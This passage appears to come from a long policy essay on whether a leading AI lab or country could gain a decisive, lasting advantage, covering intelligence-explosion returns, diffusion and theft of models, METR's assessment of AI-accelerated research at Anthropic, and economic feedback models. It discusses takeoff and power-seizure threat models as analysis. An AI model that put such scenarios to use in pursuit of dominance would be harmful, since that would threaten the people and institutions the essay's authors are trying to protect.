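times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this is less than one and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns (r) | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
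| 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With returns slightly above 1, they take three years. That is fast by ordinary standards, though less of an explosion than the last row, and it leaves a follower six months behind plenty of time to begin its own takeoff.

Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence is consistent with returns above 1. In a follow-up that Forethought published in August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden added two unknowns, the size of the initial speed-up when AI takes over and the distance to the limits of what software can do. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They therefore think the tenfold speed-up is unlikely but quite possible.

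#### Chips and experiments

Testing research ideas takes computing power, which the loop does not supply. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates how much this matters, using growth rates for laboratories' software (1.1), research computing (1.3) and labour (0.85). It gives computing power about two thirds of the weight in producing discoveries and labour one third. Total input then grows at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15, so returns are 1.1/1.15, or just under 1. In a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows. Because labour has only one third of the weight, effective returns fall to about 0.3, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

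Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps only if small experiments reveal what will work in a large model. Nobody has settled that question, and the same essay proposes testing it directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Until the question is settled, an estimate of *r* depends heavily on how important its author thinks chips are relative to ideas.

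A shortage of chips would slow the takeoff but might not help the follower. If experiments are the bottleneck, the laboratory with the most chips makes the most discoveries, and a follower that copies those discoveries still cannot test its own ideas as quickly.

### Could a gradual takeoff be enough?

Christiano, an AI researcher, predicted that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this that no single project could dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the prediction but disputed that conclusion. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more.

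1. In the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once ironclad steamships had appeared.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should do the same.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology.
4. A project could keep its lead through the takeoff by hoarding its discoveries. Spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as fast, because they depend on people and institutions, and investors would support a promising company for years without profits.

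Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo answered that far more secrets leak from a whole economy than from one company.

He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" while a one-year lead shrank to six months. He thought those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but the speeds he assumed give 5 to 50 years. The difference matters because his benchmark was 30 years, which a six-month lead meets only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

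#### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Readers criticized the fourth step, but they all missed a flaw in it that Kokotajlo later found. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

His illustration uses two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Two projects that share nothing would behave like this. But a project also uses discoveries that others have made public. If these supply 90% of its progress, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them falls sharply.

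Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so it is a year behind. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and makes up the 100 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas to itself. But if it finds a tenth of its new ideas itself, it adds only 100 a year to the ideas it can keep secret.

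Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He withdrew the argument and recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best work.

One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". Even if it does, the original argument still fails. Faster progress shortens the follower's lag and the lag needed for dominance by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. To dominate, a leader has to build up a much larger stock of private discoveries, which general progress does not provide.

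The retraction therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The industry has moved closer to that situation since 2019. Laboratories publish less, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the two companies compete with each other, and a share of new chips is only a rough guide to a share of discoveries.

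### If diffusion speeds up too

Gan's diffusion model leads to the same conclusion. The gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, where ν is the leader's speed, *a* the follower's own research and δ the rate of diffusion. If all three become ten times as large, the gap stays the same and the follower's lag shrinks from six months to 18 days. The next table uses the earlier worked example and expresses the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

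| What becomes ten times as fast | Settled gap (months of old progress) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Research on both sides, and diffusion | 6 | 0.6 |
| Research on both sides, while diffusion only doubles | 30 | 3 |
| Research on both sides, but not diffusion | 60 | 6 |
| The leader's research alone | 96 | 9.6 |

The 60-month gap is the five years in the original argument, so that argument assumes that research speeds up while copying stays at its present speed. The largest gap would take time to open. If only the leader speeds up, the gap after half a year is about 47 months of progress at the old pace, which is still very large.

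AI would speed up some kinds of copying. A follower's models could reproduce a published method in hours or help to break into the leader's servers. Software cannot easily shorten other kinds, which depend on employees changing jobs or on training runs that last for weeks. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot needed just under eight weeks to distil Claude Fable 5 and train on the results. In that time, a leader running at ten times the old pace would make what used to be 18 months of progress. Diffusion would probably speed up less than research, so the gap would grow, but by less than the simple multiplication suggests.

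### Buying or stealing the AI researcher

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether a leader could keep the benefits of the loop to itself. Suppose a laboratory uses its first model to build a second and the second to build a third, then sells access to the third. A follower could buy access and have the third model build a fourth, skipping two generations of research and perhaps even taking the lead. Chinese companies already do this on a small scale when they have Claude write and grade practice tasks for their own models.

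A leader can respond by keeping its best model to itself and selling a weaker one. It can also limit how much customers use the model, which works if research requires a great many copies. Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public could get a model of similar ability. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would hold back almost three years of progress at the old pace. But a laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue to spend on chips, and if a competitor sells a model nearly as good, followers will use that one instead. Whitfill's reply is therefore stronger when several laboratories are level at the frontier than when one is alone there.

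A rival could get around the leader's refusal to sell by stealing the AI. Aschenbrenner himself warned that a country that stole an automated researcher could start its own takeoff, and might overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. But the thief would have far fewer chips to run the AI on. Under Gan's rule that four times the computing power doubles the pace of research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would work at about 32% of the leader's speed. Suppose the theft drew the two level, and the leader was working at ten times the old pace. Six months later, the leader would have made 60 months of progress at the old pace and the thief 19, which would put the thief almost three and a half years of such progress behind.

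If the thief can steal again every two months, the gap never exceeds about 14 months of progress at the old pace. Theft can keep up with a takeoff only if it is ongoing, for example through an agent inside the laboratory whom nobody catches. A leader that expects a takeoff therefore has good reason to tighten security before it starts, because a single early copy is much less useful to the thief than continuous access.

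### Large is not the same as permanent

A takeoff has to end, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Suppose the leader goes from human-level AI to that limit in a year, and the follower takes the same path, six months behind throughout. Midway through the leader's year, the gap in capability is vast. It closes six months after the leader reaches the limit, when the follower reaches it too.

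To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use it before the follower caught up. It would have to conquer or cripple its rival, as Arbel and Tokson point out, or seize so many of the world's chips that the rival could never catch up. Fearon's objections apply to all of these options if the rival has nuclear weapons, but they are weaker here because he was thinking mainly of AGI, and a leader near the end of a takeoff might have something far more capable.

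### What the evidence showed in late 2026

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. The team examined surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

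The figure of two is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Given that reason, Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could put its methods to use quickly.

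METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

#### Faster researchers and faster research

For progress to be twice as fast, researchers must be sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the reasoning in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

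1. A model's capability comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and from experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up, the effect of extra labour goes up only with its square root. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
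3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about twelve, which is close to Cotra's figure.

If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, a six-month lead contains about one year of progress at the old pace, not the five years it would contain if all progress sped up tenfold. This estimate assumes that algorithms account for between half and two thirds of normal progress, and that researchers must work four times as fast to double the pace of algorithmic improvement. Under the same assumptions, a tenfold increase in the overall pace would require algorithms to improve 14 to 19 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work roughly 210 to 360 times as fast, and faster still once the easy ideas ran out. That would seem absurd for human staff with AI assistants,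 but less absurd for a laboratory that no longer needs people in the process.

Anthropic has measured how close it is to that point with an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, included in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

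By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous. Claude graded its own contribution, so the exact percentages may be off, but the increase is too large to dismiss as bias in its grading. These percentages measure who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done.

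#### Are followers speeding up as well?

Data from outside Anthropic also shows acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress, including its capabilities index, had sped up relative to a straight line from 2023. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. So part of the acceleration began with a new kind of model and need not come from AI doing research. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record and also above the earlier trend. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

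We would expect that tie if the leading laboratories were all speeding up together. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites company figures showing that the top tenth of users among them went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

The diffusion model offers a rough test of whether followers further back have sped up along with the leader. If the leader's speed doubles and nothing else changes, the follower's lag in the worked example first falls from six months to about five, then passes six again after nine months and settles at eight. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025. If followers had not sped up as well, their lag should have been longer by the end of 2026 than it was before October 2025.

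The measured lags for open models did not clearly lengthen between October 2025 and December 2026. This suggests that followers have accelerated too, by using AI themselves, by copying, or both. The evidence is weak because the acceleration was probably gradual and the indexes cover only released models.

### How likely is a takeoff?

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, said in November 2026 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

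Patel was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics, where systems went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these systems prove things well but show little sign of asking profound questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI laboratories mostly want to know which training recipe works, and they can find that out by persistent trial and error.

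In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil accepted that AI would make better use of a fixed stock of chips and data. But he doubted that the resulting loop would run through many orders of magnitude before it fizzled out. He put the chance of such a takeoff in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

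Christiano's prediction of a gradual takeoff started the argument in 2019, but he has become more alarmed than Erdil. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

Much of this disagreement is about *r* and how much experiments matter, and nobody has measured either well. A doubling of the pace of progress does not settle it, because even with *r* below 1, progress could speed up sharply once, when AI takes over many tasks, and then slow again. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the disagreement is about whether it compounds.

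Even Erdil's sceptical estimate is uncomfortably high for a government deciding whether to sprint. If one in ten takeoffs left the leader permanently ahead, his estimate would imply a 1 to 2% chance of a permanent lead, and Kokotajlo's more than 5%. In the invented example at the start of the debate, a sprint was worthwhile above 0.4% and an attack only above 49%, so both estimates would justify a sprint but fall far short of justifying an attack. The one in ten is also a guess, and it depends on diffusion, which takeoff forecasts mostly leave out.

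### How would anyone know that a leader was escaping?

A leader's rivals may be speeding up too, so its faster pace alone does not show that it is pulling away. The most useful comparison would be between laboratories. If METR had the same access to OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, and found that Anthropic's pace had doubled while theirs had not, the gap would be growing as the counterargument requires. So far, only Anthropic has been assessed in this way.

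Within one laboratory, a sign of returns above 1 would be that each gain in efficiency comes sooner than the last while computing power for research stays the same. If progress speeds up only as fast as the laboratory adds chips, the feedback loop is contributing little. Laboratories could publish these figures without revealing how they made the gains, though rivals would learn something even from the totals.

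A leader that was pulling away from its rivals would probably also keep its models in-house for longer and shift chips from serving customers to research. Either change could have another cause, so seeing both is stronger evidence than seeing one.

Near-simultaneous discoveries, such as the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, suggest that neither company has a real lead. If Anthropic or OpenAI began to publish results that the other could not match for a year, that would be good evidence of a real lead and would be hard to fake.

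The lag in months, the figure most people quote, would be the last measure to show a takeoff. In the worked example, it takes about nine months to return to its old value even if the leader has become ten times as fast. A government that waited for the lag to lengthen would notice the takeoff only after the leader had made progress that would have taken seven and a half years at the old pace.

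## Can economic feedback make a lead last without a takeoff?

A country could pull away from its rivals even if AI never learned to do AI research. If its companies adopted advanced AI first, they would earn more, spend some of the money on chips and power stations, and run more AI the following year. Developers would also learn from heavy use where their models fail, and so improve them faster. A rival that copied each new model within months could still fall behind in data centres, factories and income.

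Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, calls the result a decisive economic advantage. The leader has one when its lead widens by itself and nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. A small lead therefore counts if it keeps growing, even though a large one that is shrinking doesn't. A leader can have this advantage without being able or willing to coerce anyone.

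### The three gaps and the loops between them

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them:

- technology (*x*), or how much each unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it;
- deployment (*z*), or how widely the economy uses AI;
- hardware (*h*), or the chips, data centres and energy available to run it.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

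Three numbers, λx, λz and λh, describe what each gap would do if left alone. A negative number means that the gap closes as the follower copies, adopts or builds. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. Three more numbers link the gaps:

- β is learning by doing. Wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology.
- ρ is the opposite link. Better technology is cheaper and more reliable, so businesses find more uses for it.
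- μ is reinvestment. The richer side builds more hardware.

Once any head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

- technology: λx·x + β·z
- deployment: λz·z + ρ·x
- hardware: λh·h + μ·y

where *y* is the income gap. These equations apply while hardware is plentiful. If deployment outruns hardware, the extra demand is useless because there are no chips to serve it. The technology gap then depends on *h* instead of *z*, and the shortage holds deployment back.

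Suppose technology diffuses, so that λx is negative, and hardware is plentiful. For a given technology gap, deployment settles where its two terms cancel, at z = ρx/(−λz). Learning by doing then adds βρx/(−λz) to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes −λx·x. The gap widens if the first is larger, which means

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of this loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Both numbers on the right are negative, so their product is positive.

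When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader earns more, builds more hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more again. If ordinary investment responds quickly, the income gap is *x* + *h*, and the same reasoning gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader. It slows everyone down, but the richer side can buy its way out sooner. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

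### Three cases

Sytsma gives illustrative values for different views of the future. In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls and followers catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel" case, followers also copy quickly, but using the technology improves it a great deal. The "stable gap" case lies between the two. Putting these values into the two conditions gives the results below, with the strength of the loop first and the forces closing the gap second.

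| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 against 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225, widens | 0.01 against 0.015, closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04, widens | 0.09 against 0.02, widens |

In the stable gap case, the leader would pull away if it had unlimited chips. But its deployment soon outgrows its hardware, and reinvestment is too weak to keep the feedback loop going. The gap then closes so slowly, taking about 32 years to halve, that it looks stable over Sytsma's 20-year simulation.

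The hardware limit also slows the flywheel, but the lead keeps growing because the leader reinvests more and learns more from each deployment. The logarithmic gap would double about every year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. At the slower rate, a leader with 1.5 times its follower's income would have 2.25 times as much after four and a half years, five times after nine and 26 times after thirteen and a half.

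If the leader had started with an income 22% higher instead of 50% higher, it would still reach each of those stages, but four and a half years later. In an economy like this, a short lead delays dominance but doesn't prevent it. Arbel and Tokson's evidence that leads last only months would then matter only if the diffusion that keeps leads short also makes λx strongly negative.

Economic feedback might make a lead last without a takeoff, but when hardware is scarce, this depends on technology spreading much more slowly than frontier AI appears to. The lowest λx Sytsma allows is −0.30, at which a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap a month, which corresponds to a λx of about −1.27. With that value, the flywheel case still diverges when hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.25) but converges when it is scarce (0.09 against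 0.13). The comparison is loose, because Gan's figure rests on its own assumptions and describes frontier AI, while Sytsma's *x* covers the technology of the whole economy, including factories, which take longer to copy than a model.

### What 4,000 simulations showed

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment. Ordinary capital adjusts to new technology at once in the fast version and builds up gradually in the slow one. During the head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, the leader gains an extra advantage in all three areas. At the top of the range for this advantage, two years would give the leader a sevenfold lead in each area, so a "24-month head start" can mean much more than being two years ahead.

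Sytsma marks the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start (months) | Converge, fast investment (%) | Reach hundredfold gap, fast investment (%) | Reach hundredfold gap, slow investment (%) |
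|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 20.6 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 | 21.6 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

In the remaining runs the gap widens slowly. After 20 years the leader has, on average, about 1.3 times the follower's income, a lead that few people would call decisive.

The share of runs that converge hardly changes with the length of the head start. This follows from the model's mathematics and is not a finding about AI, because whether a gap grows depends on the λs and the links, not on the gap's size. Even a ten-year head start would leave the share at about 20%. With a longer head start, runs that diverge reach a hundredfold gap sooner, so more of them do so within the 20 years. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of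 growing forever.

#### Why the shares are not forecasts

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, which means a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma labels these runs "intelligence explosion present". Another 80 came from the hardware moat and two from the development flywheel alone.

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs, or 2,500, assumed self-reinforcing technology from the outset. The totals can be split on that basis:

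| Outcome after 20 years | Technology gap closes by itself (about 1,500 runs) | Technology gap widens by itself (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Converges | 56% | none |
| Diverges, below hundredfold | 38% | 22% |
| Reaches hundredfold | 5% | 78% |

Without self-reinforcing technology, economic feedback therefore produced extreme dominance in roughly one run in eighteen. Someone who accepted the other assumptions but gave self-reinforcement a one-in-five chance would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of runs instead of 51%.

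The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's work on software feedback. Sytsma starts with software efficiency that doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Sytsma then guesses that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that half remains as a lasting gap between the two sides. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5.

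A λx of 0.05 counts as an intelligence explosion, although at that rate a technology gap would take 14 years to double. Some of the 1,942 runs may therefore look more like a slow industrial boom than a fast takeoff. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years for this group and 14.5 years for the others. Some runs in this group took only three years.

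Another problem is that Sytsma draws β and ρ each evenly from 0 to 1, but admits that neither has any empirical precedent. Their product averages 0.25, while the forces opposing the flywheel never exceed 0.108 when technology diffuses, so with plentiful hardware most draws will diverge because of the ranges chosen. Real values of β might be close to zero if developers learn little from watching customers, or if synthetic data works as well.

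Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably under its owners' control. If people still do much of the work, each additional AI adds less to output and the feedback loops weaken. The simulations show that a lead can grow without a takeoff and which measurements would reveal it, but they can't show how likely such growth is.

#### Acting late

Sytsma then asked what a follower could do after noticing that the leader's income had reached five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. These are the shares of hundredfold gaps that the strongest version of each prevented:

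| Response | Technology gap widens by itself | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If technology reinforces itself, denial mostly delays the outcome, by a little over a year on average. It works better in the other cases because it weakens several links of the feedback loop at once, and breaking the loop lets the gap close again.

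The full results are more mixed than Sytsma's claim in the article that early, weak action beats strong action taken later. When technology reinforces itself, timing matters a great deal, and strong denial that starts early prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. In the other cases, strength matters too. At the same fivefold gap, weak denial succeeds 30% of the time and strong denial 93%, although these figures come from only about 80 runs.

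The exercise does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such controls. Such a country would need allies or a monopoly on something essential to the leader, and the model includes neither.

### Who would benefit from the loops?

The country with the best models may not deploy them most widely. Sytsma points out that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the frontier model. Economic feedback might then favour the follower.

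*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, produces that kind of reversal. The United States stays ahead while AI assists human workers, because it has better computing infrastructure and more mature companies. When AI agents work independently, their number and ability matter more, and China may narrow the gap in output or overtake the United States. Sytsma's model starts with one leader that has every advantage, so it can produce this result only if the modeller makes China the leader from the start.

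There is still little data on actual use. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people in richer countries use Claude more. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, while India's was 0.27 times. If heavy users gain more productivity, AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up. But the data is little help in comparing the United States and China, since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It also doesn't show whether use makes the next model better, which is what β depends on.

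Even governments that want dominance treat AI's economic effect as an open question. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), President Trump's economic advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let industrialising countries pull ahead of the rest of the world. They asked whether AI would do the same, but called its future impact uncertain and instead measured investment, performance and adoption.

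### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson proposed a simpler mechanism in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country cannot quickly turn money into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would increase its output further. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, although most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

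When two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But if each economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger one grows faster and its share keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. In the following example, two economies begin with 60% and 40% of world output and growth rates of 6% and 4%.

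| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards, the larger economy's output becomes infinite under the formula, so physical limits would have to end the process. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to reach almost all of world output.

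#### Trade and dependence

Countries that trade grow partly as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A lead in AI might lift the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

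But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson replies that if every country's output fell to a third, the largest economy would still be the largest, and a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small loss once output was doubling every year or even every week. The leader could also cut itself off gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

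In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson gave a better reason to doubt the leader's bargaining power. If a company is only six months ahead in AI, ASML can refuse its terms and wait for the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to build rival machines within six months. Davidson thought that going to the suppliers would take many months longer, since ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output. On this point, short leads help the rest of the world, because a supplier that expects a second buyer soon has little reason to accept the first buyer's terms.

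#### Diffusion again

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Rivals could take apart the leader's machines and distil its models, and the leader's own companies would spread the technology in pursuit of profit. For example, an American AI could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to make better robots in existing factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales, and Chinese competitors might take the business instead.

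Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc extending today's export controls against authoritarian states, but also considers a small group that seizes power and wants to dominate.

Diffusion may help followers less than past catch-up growth suggests. Japan and China grew quickly by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation removes that source of growth, because a poor country can no longer grow by making its cheap labour more productive. A follower with its own factories and good AI, such as China, would suffer much less than a poor country without either.

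Kokotajlo returned to the 2019 argument that copying would stay at human speed, so foreign engineers would understand a product only after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because copiers start with clues. The two then realized they had been imagining different scenarios, since Kokotajlo had assumed that only one country had superintelligence. Davidson granted that a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion might leave Germany unable to keep up, but that scenario depends on a takeoff, which the economic argument was meant to do without.

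Davidson expected other countries to obtain AI about as good as the leader's once the software explosion ended. By then, the leader would need to own more than half the world's useful physical capital, and its ability to do so depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson considers the extreme case of a single company that starts with $1 trillion of equipment against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its equipment doubled every month, the company would pass $400 trillion in nine months. At Davidson's earlier estimate of one doubling a year after AGI, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else grew. Davidson later came to think faster doubling was more plausible at the end of a software explosion, but would still bet against the company.

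#### Making the lead permanent

Accelerating growth must stop when technology reaches its limits, and other countries would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, the claims would preserve the existing imbalance. They would increase it only if the first country to arrive could take more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

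In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy objected, much as Fearon does, that wealth does not bring domination while nuclear deterrence holds. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this, but answered that such a rich country would eventually develop technology that could remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. Its rivals would see their share of world output shrinking long before then, while their nuclear weapons still worked.

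## Would longer or shorter leads be safer, and can policy change them?

When a capability spreads quickly, rival states have less to fear from the leader, but criminals and terrorists are likely to get the capability too. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects their access to be the larger threat to physical security. Nuclear deterrence restrains governments, but if AGI let anyone design a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. Slower diffusion would reduce that danger, but it would also lengthen leads, which raises both the value of being first and the fear of being second.

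In the invented example at the start of the debate, a six-month lead did not justify a sprint unless the lead might become permanent. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would justify one even with no chance of permanence. Lengthening the lead this much would matter less for war. The follower in the simpler bargaining example would still not attack over a two-year lead, and the leader in Bas and Coe's model would be tempted to attack whether it expected its rival to catch up in six months or two years. On these numbers, the changes policy could realistically make would affect the temptation to sprint more than the temptation to attack.

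### What each measure does to a lead

In Gan's diffusion model, a policy can change the leader's speed, the follower's own research or the rate of diffusion. The next table shows the results of making one change at a time to the earlier worked example, once the gap has settled.

| Change | Measure that might cause it | Lag in months | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 9.2 |
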